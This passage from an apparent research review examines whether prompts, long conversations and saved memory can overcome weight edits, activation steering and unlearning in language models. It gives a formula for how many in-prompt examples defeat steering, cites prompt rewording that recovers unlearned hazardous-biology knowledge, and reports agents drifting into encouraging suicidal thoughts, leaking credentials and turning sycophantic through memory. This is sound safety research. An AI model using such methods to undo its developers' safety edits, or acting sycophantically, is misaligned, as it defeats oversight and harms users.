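However much a context changes the vectors z, it can't change the matrices, so no prompt can write along d. A bias could add a fixed amount along d, but that amount would be the same for every prompt.

The argument depends on the edit being complete and on the details of the network. Gemma, for instance, multiplies each entry of an MLP's output by a learned number before adding it to the running vector. This can create a component along d where there was none. If d points along (1, 1), the vector (1, −1) has no component along d, but doubling its first entry gives (2, −1), which has one. A developer would have to account for this scaling when computing the edit. Rounding the weights after the edit could also put back a small component.

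Weaker edits don't guarantee this. If an edit removes 80% of what each matrix writes along d, a context could restore the original amount by changing the inputs so that the remaining 20% grows fivefold. Normalisation limits how large the inputs can become, but it doesn't rule this out. If an edit strengthens a direction, as the brevity edit of Glass and colleagues did, a context can still shift the matrices' output either way along that direction.

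A context can even exactly cancel an edit that adds something to a matrix. In a block without skip connections, suppose the matrix is again the identity and an edit changes its rows to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The matrix now turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 1), where before it left the input unchanged. If a context changes that input by (0, −1), the edited matrix outputs (1, 0) again. The implicit update is exactly the negative of the edit, although the stored weights haven't changed. Knowledge edits often add a rank-one matrix, as this one does, so a prompt could in principle cancel such an edit for a particular question. Experiments would be needed to show whether any real prompt produces the necessary change in attention.

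Even completely removing a direction only prevents that direction from returning, and a behaviour may depend on more than one. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusal returned while the edit stayed almost intact, so those networks could produce refusals through other mechanisms. Training may have had to strengthen those mechanisms first, which a context cannot do because it changes only the activations passing through existing connections.

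That may be enough, because a prompt can describe the old goal and ask the model to pursue it, much as Sen Sharma and colleagues' coding model took its sub-tasks from the prompt. Removing d would prevent a model from following such an instruction only if the model needed d to read it or act on it.

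## Whether context can overcome activation steering

A developer can steer a model away from a behaviour by adding the same vector to its activations at every token, while a user can keep adding text that encourages the behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering and context combine, and found that, within limits, simply adding the two effects together predicts which one prevails.

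### How steering and examples add up

Bigelow and colleagues treat an answer as a choice between showing a behaviour and not showing it. If p is the probability of showing it, the log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, 2 when p is 88% and −4 when p is about 2%. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the log-odds after some evidence equals the starting log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Their formula has the same form:

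log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting tendency, m is the steering strength (negative when steering away from the behaviour), and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The constant a sets how far each unit of steering shifts the starting tendency, γ sets how much the examples count as evidence, and α sets how quickly the effect of later examples declines.

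The steering term rests on the assumption that the model represents the behaviour as a direction d in its activations, and that the log-odds rises in proportion to the amount of d. Under that assumption, adding m·d raises the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a simplified model of language, where steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a factor that depends exponentially on the steering strength, so the log-odds changes linearly with that strength.

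The evidence term grows more slowly than the number of examples, N, because language models learn less from later examples. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to 1/n^α, then the total evidence from N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a user has to quadruple the number of examples to double the evidence.

### How well the formula fits

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The sets tested for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each prompt listed 0 to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona, followed by a new question. Bigelow and colleagues added a difference-of-means steering vector at one layer and tested it at 33 strengths.

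They fitted a, b, γ and α to the average probability of the persona's answer, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 on average across the five sets. The correlation was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.96 in a task without personas, where the prompt taught Llama to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

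These correlations slightly overstate the formula's accuracy because they include easy cases. With many examples in the prompt, the persona's answer was close to certain at every steering strength. Predicting how many examples it takes to reach 50% is a harder test. The correlation on that test was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen, which is still very good for a formula with four constants.

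The formula describes averages, and single prompts can behave differently. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the intended effect on average for all seven types of prompt they used to build vectors, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what they intended. Bigelow and colleagues also found no clear effect from steering in some models, such as phi-4-mini. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked at only one or a few layers.

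A yes-or-no question about a persona is also much simpler than a goal. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends this description of context from two options to six emotions, and tracks how a story shifts a model's probabilities among them. Nobody seems to have fitted the formula to a model choosing between goals in a long task.

### The number of examples that flips the behaviour

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds passes zero. Setting the formula to zero gives

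γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)

Dividing by γ and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the flip point:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the behaviour is the more likely outcome without any examples, and there is no flip point to compute. Otherwise, take the illustrative values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 4², or 16 examples. Steering against the behaviour at m = −1 raises it to 6², or 36, and steering at m = −2 raises it to 8², or 64. The table gives the probability of the behaviour for the same made-up values:

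| Examples in the prompt | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

A developer who tested the strongest steering with short prompts would see the behaviour about once in 3,000 answers and might conclude that it had gone. The same model would show it in most answers after 100 examples in the prompt. Steering raises the number of examples needed to produce the behaviour, but enough examples still produce it. The first unit of steering takes 20 more examples to overcome, and the second takes another 28.

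In practice, context length limits how many examples a user can supply. If a prompt had room for 10,000 examples, the evidence term in the made-up case could reach 100, and the developer would need m = −48 to counter it. Real steering probably can't be that strong. For Llama, the formula held only between about m = −3 and m = 3 for the three dark personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist sets. Beyond some strength, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50% even with very long prompts, which suggests that the steering was breaking the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also builds on the formula, but relies on it only where interventions change the model's outputs predictably.

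The threshold also depends on α being less than 1. If the evidence added by each later example shrank faster than that, the total evidence would have a limit, and strong enough steering could outweigh a prompt of any length. Bigelow and colleagues tested at most 128 examples, so the formula is an extrapolation beyond that.

Model size may also matter. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the persona after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more. If larger models generally learn faster from their prompts, they would need fewer extra examples to overcome steering that shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

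### Steering over real conversations

The persona experiments made it easier for context to overcome steering, because the researchers wrote every earlier answer to fit the persona. In an ordinary conversation, the steered model writes its own answers. If the steering works at first, the early answers become examples of the steered behaviour, and the context increasingly reinforces the steering.

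This may help explain the results of Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to conceal a mistake, such as a security flaw it had missed while reviewing code, and steered it towards honesty. A second copy of the model played the user and asked about one aspect of the failure at a time. Over five turns in each of 20 scenarios, the steered model stayed about as honest as an unsteered model that had been told to be honest. Steering towards compassion also kept working over ten turns, despite a system prompt that called for dismissive replies.

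Five or ten turns are few compared with 128 examples, so these results don't contradict the formula. They do show that steering can withstand a direct instruction for a while. However, when Herbster and colleagues added a fixed vector at every token, the model repeated itself more, and in the compassion test its answers became less coherent as the conversation went on.

Tests of other methods give mixed results. *DIAL* (2026) describes a learned steering method whose overall score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version trained with earlier conversation turns in half of its examples stayed between 1.33 and 1.49. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tests steering over 20 turns. Its method, which filters out features that the steering vector shares with unrelated concepts, kept a combined concept and fluency score of 80%, while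 other methods drifted. Some drift that people attribute to context may therefore come from a poorly chosen vector.

A model can also drift from its usual persona without any steering. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that measures how far three open models have moved from their usual assistant persona. The models stayed close to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but moved away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama-3.3-70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

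In response, Lu and colleagues adjusted the activations only when they left their normal range along the assistant direction, moving them back into it. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without weakening the models' abilities. Herbster and colleagues' two newer methods are also selective, acting only when an activation falls below a threshold.

Context can outweigh a constant push along a direction, but not a rule that limits how low the component can go. Suppose a long conversation lowers the component from 3 to −5. A constant push of 4 leaves it at −1, and a longer conversation could lower it further. A rule that resets anything below 0 to 2 leaves it at 2, however far below 0 the conversation took it. The flip-point formula assumes a constant push, so it doesn't apply to such rules or to an edit that removes a direction completely.

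### When the same steering has the opposite effect

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a unit of steering counts the same in every context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where this assumption fails. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. To find a direction for factual truth, they gave the model general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with each possible answer. They then fitted a classifier to separate the activations for true answers from those for false ones.

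Lampinen and colleagues' first classifier labeled false answers as true when the prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The direction it had found might have tracked only which answer the model was expected to give. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the classifier's training data, so that it had to find a direction that separated true from false in both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

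Even this sturdier direction reversed during some conversations, including one in which an AI discussed its own consciousness and another in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. By the end of each, false answers to questions on the conversation's topic scored as more factual than true ones, while scores on general science questions changed little. The model's accuracy in answering the chakra questions also fell, from 78% with an empty prompt to zero after the conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

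Conversations scripted by other sources had much the same effect as one that Gemma had taken part in. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed the representations much less than the conversations did, and a story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may just be worse at using long contexts.

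Another experiment used a separate steering direction, taken from the token before the answer. In an empty context, steering along this direction pushed the model towards saying yes to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed the model towards saying no, but after the conversation about consciousness it kept its usual effect. The reversal occurred in one of the two conversations tested and involved a different direction from the one that tracked factual truth, so it doesn't show what caused the earlier changes.

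One reversal is enough to show that a can change sign with the context. In the made-up case, steering at m = −2 should hold the behaviour to 1.8% after 16 examples. If the conversation had turned a from 2 to −2, the same steering would raise the behaviour to 98%, well above the 50% expected without steering. Stronger steering would then raise it further. Limiting an activation to a fixed range wouldn't help either, because the range would now keep the model on the wrong side. A developer who finds a direction using short prompts, as Glass and colleagues did for refusal and brevity, can't assume that it will mean the same thing after an hour of conversation.

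### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering can also fail when the user does nothing to counter it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered them towards unrelated topics, such as cooking terms. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. They used another language model to find explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and to score the text before and after them.

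Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of them. The other four models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. In one case, Llama was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation that included a stray reference to a law of optics.

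McKenzie and colleagues ran several controls:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No steering, all models | No restarts in 7,892 answers |
| Llama steered with vectors from random Wikipedia articles | Recovered in 3.6% of answers |
| Llama steered, with 26 features linked to self-correction switched off | Recovered in 2.8% |
| Llama steered, with 26 random features switched off | Recovered in 4.2% |
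| Llama unsteered, continuing an off-topic opening | Restarted in 7–13.5%, and about 95% of restarts helped |
| Llama steered on the same questions, with no opening supplied | Restarted in 2–3%, and about 50% of restarts helped |

The first two rows indicate that steering causes the restarts and that the effect doesn't depend on one way of making the vector. The next two suggest that particular features contribute, although switching them off removed only about a quarter of the recoveries. The last two are the most informative because they show that off-topic text is enough to trigger restarts, even if the model doesn't detect the steering. Llama restarted more often when it only read off-topic text than when steering was active.

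Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. In another experiment, Llama's continuations under steering scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 when they followed on-topic text from an unsteered model, and 54.5 when they followed Llama's own correction. Relevant text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text does, or correcting the mistake may activate other internal mechanisms.

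A user can strengthen this resistance by adding one sentence to the prompt. When told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, Llama explicitly recovered in 14.8% of answers, up from 3.8%. The real recovery rate could be higher, since the researchers counted only answers that announced a restart. They built a test for silent recoveries but discarded it because it gave high scores to many answers that a human reader rated low.

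These results may not apply to an edited goal. When a model asked about closets writes a paragraph about cooking, the error is plain from the question in the prompt. But a model edited to pursue high ratings instead of the user's benefit could stay on topic in every answer. It might give a relevant, well-written and slightly flattering answer, and nothing in the text would look like a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete topics partly because models have difficulty recognising more abstract steering as abnormal, and a goal is about as abstract as a steering target can be.

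A steered model might similarly correct itself if its edited goal did produce text that clashed with the prompt, such as an obvious lie when the system prompt demanded complete honesty. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards dishonesty or harm, which they describe as the most important open case. They also warn that the same resistance could interfere with beneficial steering, because the model cannot distinguish that from an attack.

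### Whether any of this is erosion

Context did not erode the edit in any of these experiments. The steering vector kept its length and direction, the software kept applying it, and the weights stayed the same. Any implicit weight update lasted only as long as the prompt. In the formula, a prompt changes N and perhaps, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiment suggests, the value of a while the conversation lasts. Further training could change a, b and γ for every later user.

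A fresh context therefore restores the edit's original effect. In the made-up case, a model steered at m = −2 shows the behaviour in 88% of answers after 100 examples, but in only 0.03% when the user opens an empty conversation, provided the software hasn't saved text from the old one. Developers can therefore test whether the context brought the old behaviour back by checking whether it disappears in an empty conversation. If it doesn't, the weights or the steering software may have changed.

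The effect of context can also reverse within a single conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations of the relevant facts switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. After the chakra conversation, they added one exchange in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them, which moved the representations much of the way back. A user's request for a review would not restore an edit that training had removed from the weights.

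There is some evidence, though only from one vector in one model, that a steering vector can still work after ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights. Herbster and colleagues steered a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, using an honesty vector they had computed from the original model. Its score on a standard honesty test rose from 46% to between 75% and 79%, well above the original model's 56%.

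For someone relying on the edit, the difference between context overcoming it and training eroding it may matter less than it sounds. Freezing the weights doesn't increase the amount of context needed to overcome the edit, and some tasks can't be restarted with a fresh context. A coding agent may work for hours in one context, reading thousands of lines that the developer never saw, so tests of the edit should include contexts at least as long as those the model will handle in use.

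## Whether context can bring back unlearned knowledge

Activation steering leaves a model's knowledge in place, so, as expected, enough context can overcome it. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from the weights, but a prompt can still seem to bring it back. This shows that the unlearning was incomplete only if the prompt draws out knowledge that the weights still hold, as when a hint leads the model to an answer that isn't in the prompt. The prompt may instead supply the missing knowledge, as when a user pastes in a news article that the model has forgotten and asks about it.

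Giving the same prompt to a model that never trained on the material can help show whether the prompt brought back unlearned knowledge or supplied the answers itself. Suppose the prompt raises that model's score from 10% to 40%, and the unlearned model's score from 10% to 70%. The prompt then accounts for about 30 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 30 probably came from knowledge still in its weights. Researchers seldom have this comparison because it requires training another model from scratch.

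In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, an early attempt to draw out unlearned knowledge, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Adding a summary of the story or the opening lines of the first book to the prompt raised a score for how well the model continued Harry Potter text. But the score rewards names and terms from the books, and a summary supplies some of those. Their trivia test is more convincing, because the unlearned model answered short questions at least as well as the original with no added context. Much of the knowledge must therefore have stayed in the weights.

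### Why perfect unlearning may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that context can defeat even perfect unlearning. In their example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and its developer removes the concept completely to stop the model from reasoning about tigers. The model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about it. The developer could remove "big" and "striped" as well, but then the model couldn't reason about zebras.

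At best, unlearning leaves a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the material. No unlearning method can stop such a model from learning about the material from a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to have limits too. Their paper reports no experiments, and its argument covers only unlearning meant to stop a model from doing something, not unlearning for privacy.

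*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biology relevant to weapons. On one test of that knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and a model trained on unfiltered data answered well, although the filtered models had never learned the material.

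The argument still depends on someone having the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, its user could search for it directly, so the model may add little. It adds more when the user supplies a small part and the model works out the rest, as in the tiger example. Shumailov and colleagues note that developers can't easily foresee what a model can infer from harmless pieces.

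The information also has to fit in the context. The biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used for further training total about 150 million tokens, while the longest context in CL-bench, a benchmark for learning from context, is 65,000 tokens (*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, 2026). Someone with a single question needs only the right passage, but a task that draws on a whole field at once might need more than a prompt can hold.

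Finally, the model has to be able to use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. *CL-bench* (2026) sets harder tasks, such as applying an unfamiliar system of rules. GPT-5.1, the best model in its February 2026 evaluation, solved 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tested twelve methods for improving on this, but they helped little compared with giving the model the full context. Newer models probably do better, and the argument gets stronger as models improve.

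### When unlearning blocks supplied knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found evidence against Shumailov and colleagues' further claim that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. They tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. Models trained this way did poorly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

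Circuit breaking has the opposite weakness to filtering. It quickly stopped working after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the biology tests stayed the same. A developer who will freeze the model might therefore prefer circuit breaking, and one who expects others to train it further might prefer filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining the two gave the best protection overall, although nothing they tried withstood both fine-tuning on the subject and passages supplied in the prompt.

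Other unlearning methods interfere with knowledge supplied in the prompt, often by accident. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) made two small models forget facts about invented authors, then asked about those authors with the answer in the prompt. All six methods tested made the models worse at answering these questions. On Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%. With RMU, which pushes activations on the forgotten material towards random directions, the model often produced strings of meaningless word fragments.

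Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose "context-aware unlearning". Ordinary unlearning methods penalise the model for recalling the forgotten material, and many also reward it for keeping everything else. Context-aware unlearning also penalises any difference between the new model's answer probabilities and the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact, so the model learns to use the fact only when it is in the prompt. The table gives scores from a language model judge, where 1 is best. NPO trains a model away from its old answers, and UNDIAL trains it towards altered ones.

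| Method and model | Fact in the prompt, standard → context-aware | No fact in the prompt, standard → context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Gemma-2B-IT | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| RMU, Qwen3-8B | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| NPO, Gemma-2B-IT | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| NPO, Qwen3-8B | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| UNDIAL, Gemma-2B-IT | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen3-8B | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.38 → 0.39 |

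With RMU, the models went from almost never using a fact supplied in the prompt to almost always using it, but they still couldn't recall it unaided. A developer can therefore adjust recall and the use of supplied facts largely separately. With NPO, forgetting became slightly weaker. Most of these prompts stated the answer outright, and scores fell when Peng and colleagues placed it in longer or contradictory text.

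### Drawing out what the weights still hold

Studies that try to draw out unlearned knowledge seem to conflict. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then reworded the prompts without adding the answers or changing the weights. On average, this recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those in a test of hazardous biology. Sampling repeatedly from the unlearned models recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively.

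To explain this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each word of a question affects the answer. When a model still answered a news question correctly after unlearning, it relied on much the same words as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for questions it now got wrong. On their account, unlearning mostly broke the link between a question's key words and an answer that the weights still held.

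The biology figure is the least convincing because those questions were multiple-choice. A model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. The researchers also tried several wordings of each question, which made a lucky guess more likely. Lucky guesses are much less likely on the news and book questions, which had open answers. Even for those, a model that had never read the material would have been a better comparison than repeated sampling.

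Xu and colleagues report that prompts recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge. They used the unlearned Yi-6B whose accuracy on the targeted material had stayed at zero after compression. With five examples from the forgotten set in the prompt, accuracy was 0.01%. Rewording the prompts, or adding text meant to get around safety training, raised it only to 0.03%. Training the model on the forgotten set raised accuracy to 78.2%, almost its original level.

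But unlearning had ruined this model. Even at a slightly lower learning rate, the same method left Yi-6B unable to solve any problems in a school maths test, where the original solved 40%. A model in that state can't use examples of any kind, so the failure of five examples is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. Zhang and colleagues chose settings that kept their models working. When they trained for longer, their models tended to give irrelevant or nonsensical answers. Further training after unlearning can rebuild what a damaged model has lost, which a prompt can't do.

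Further training can teach a model knowledge again as well as recover what remained. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training on a tenth of the forgotten set brought accuracy back to 67%, but those examples contained some of the missing material. Recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence that the model had kept some of the knowledge. It still isn't conclusive, because the collapsed model had also lost its general abilities, and regaining them would raise accuracy on almost any text.

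Further training didn't always restore the unlearned knowledge. After unlearning at five times the learning rate, even training on the whole forgotten set raised accuracy to only 2%, because the model was damaged beyond repair. A more selective method, which changes only the most influential weights, came closer to what developers want. It cut accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it to only 31.5%. However, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible" because they limited the data used to reverse it.

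### How the verdict depends on the purpose

If a person asks a company to remove their records from a model, the company must make sure prompts can't extract them. But the same person might later paste in their own file and ask for a summary, which the model should be able to write. Peng and colleagues consider cases like this, as well as copyrighted books. A model that produces gibberish whenever a certain name comes up is less useful and might also reveal whose data the company removed.

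If a developer wants to stop anyone from using a model for something dangerous, it doesn't matter where the model gets the knowledge. Context-aware unlearning would restore the ability the developer wanted to block. Some developers might want to block the ability for some users and allow it for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a model without dangerous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains it.

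### What carries over to goals

Shumailov and colleagues' argument looks stronger for goals than for knowledge. A prompt can state a goal such as "get the highest rating you can from the user" in one line, and a capable model already has most of the skills to pursue it, whereas a body of knowledge may be hard to find and too long for a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar difference between knowledge and tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. Other researchers had trained models on data filtered to remove toxic text, and a few examples in a prompt could still make those models behave badly.

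A model that pursues its old goal when a prompt tells it to may just be following instructions, as a model that never had the goal might. To test whether the goal survived the edit, researchers would need prompts that never state it, such as situations in which the model used to pursue it, and a comparison with a model that never had it. Nobody appears to have run this test on an edited goal.

In the closest experiment, from *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to change the weights of six models so that a system prompt could no longer make them adopt a persona, such as a flattering or an evil one. The edited model may still be able to describe the persona, but it should not act it out. For each persona, they tested 50 new questions with five newly worded instructions.

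Standard unlearning methods did badly. After unlearning an impolite persona with NPO, Llama-3.1-8B was much less able to reproduce its old rude answers, but its new answers were almost as rude as before. Its score for suppressing the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. A developer who checked only whether the model could repeat its old answers would have thought that NPO had largely worked. RMU scored 75.0 for suppression, but the quality of the model's answers fell to 1.0 out of 100.

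Li and colleagues then trained models with a new method, PACE. It finds the direction in a model's activations that separates answers in the unwanted persona from good answers to the same questions, then trains the model to keep its activations on the side of the good answers even when prompted to adopt the persona. PACE consistently suppressed the personas in all six models and kept the quality of answers high, but it moderately reduced general ability. So an explicit instruction doesn't always override a change to the weights. But these tests used a single system prompt to request the persona, and the flip-point formula suggests that a long run of examples could have a stronger effect.

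## Memory that carries over between conversations

A prompt that overcomes an edit normally stops working when a new conversation begins with an empty context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this reset to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. People with the condition can get by with diaries and notebooks, and developers have given AI models similar help with software that saves text from one session and adds it to the context of a later one. A model can therefore behave differently after a month of use even if its weights are frozen.

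### How stored text removes the reset

Besides notes about users, the saved text can include project instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, or old records that resemble the current request. Agents can also write instructions for their own later sessions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a standing prompt tells agents to record decisions, opinions and lessons, and to document mistakes to avoid repeating them.

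Let Mₜ be the stored text at time t, and let r(x, Mₜ) be the part of it that the software adds to a request x. One cycle then has two steps:

y is drawn from p(y | x, r(x, Mₜ); θ), and Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, x, y)

Here y is the model's output and U is the rule for writing, summarising and deleting memories. The weights θ stay fixed, but each output can change the memory, which can change later outputs. Ordinary in-context learning is the special case in which U empties the memory after every conversation.

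*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent saving a note and later acting on it. A user asks a coding agent to write a script that checks whether a service is working. The agent writes it and saves a note about the procedure. In a later session, the user asks for the check, and the agent retrieves its note, follows it and exposes login credentials. Nobody attacked the agent or trained the model between the sessions.

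Developers accept such risks because memory is useful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant that, without memory, spends Monday morning retrying the fix that crashed the software on Friday.

### Stored text and weight updates compared

| | Stored text | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts until someone deletes or rewrites it, but matters only when the software retrieves it | Can affect any request until further training or a return to older weights |
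| Readability | People can read it, though they may not foresee its effects | People can't read what the model learned directly from the numbers |
| Deletion | A developer can remove one entry | Restoring older weights also removes everything else learned since |
| Capacity | The context window limits how much the model can use at once | Billions of weights can store far more, and training can build new internal features |
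| Spread between copies | Anyone can copy a file, even to a different model | Copies have to share the updated weights |

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) supports the point about deletion. The agents in the study saved users' claims as guidance and applied them to unrelated subjects. Editing the saved note brought the failure rate back to the level seen within a single session.

Some of these advantages are weaker in practice. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising distorts stored text, so "prefers short answers" might eventually become "never wants an explanation". Some systems also store vectors of numbers that people can't read. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers updates much more dangerous if they are unreadable and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested.

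Stored text is still only a prompt, so unlike a weight update, it can't restore a direction that an edit has completely removed.

### Drift as context accumulates

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked the question again. In some tasks, two models debated or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds, using 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas. In others, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic online, then answered 51 survey questions. The table shows how often stated beliefs changed:

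| Model | Debate | Persuasion using facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The debate figures partly reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers picked safety questions on which the two models had disagreed. The smallest changes could be random variation. But actions changed too. When Geng and colleagues had models choose between tools that implied different positions, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases after a debate. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

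Removing the obviously relevant text may not prevent such changes. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each survey question and found no consistent effect. In one set of tests on conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases with the full text and in 83–90% with up to 200 sentences masked. A developer who deletes only the notes that mention an edited goal could miss others that affect it. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs right after each task, so they don't know how long the changes last.

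Lu and colleagues found less sign of steady accumulation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas (coding, writing, therapy and philosophy), with other models playing the users. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in how close the next answer was to the usual assistant persona, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. How close the model was to that persona therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, although users' messages also depend on the conversation so far. If the same is true across sessions, a practical request might bring a model back to its usual persona even when its memory is full of emotional conversations.

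### Experiments with memory kept across sessions

An agent may fail more often over time simply because its work gets harder. Al-Tawaha and colleagues saw this when they ran an email agent on an Enron mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory. They therefore saved copies of an agent's memory after different amounts of history and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record.

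In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, each with about 4,000 interactions, violations such as revealing one patient's details to another generally became more frequent as harmless history accumulated. Violation rates reached 30–50% with memory systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed at 10–20% with one that kept only recent text. Shuffling the history usually left the upward trend in place, so the stored content mattered more than its order. The violations were mistakes and don't imply a change of goal. The rates also don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

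Memory can also work against an honesty edit. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5–44.9% with it. The agents sometimes treated a user's stored beliefs as preferences to reinforce.

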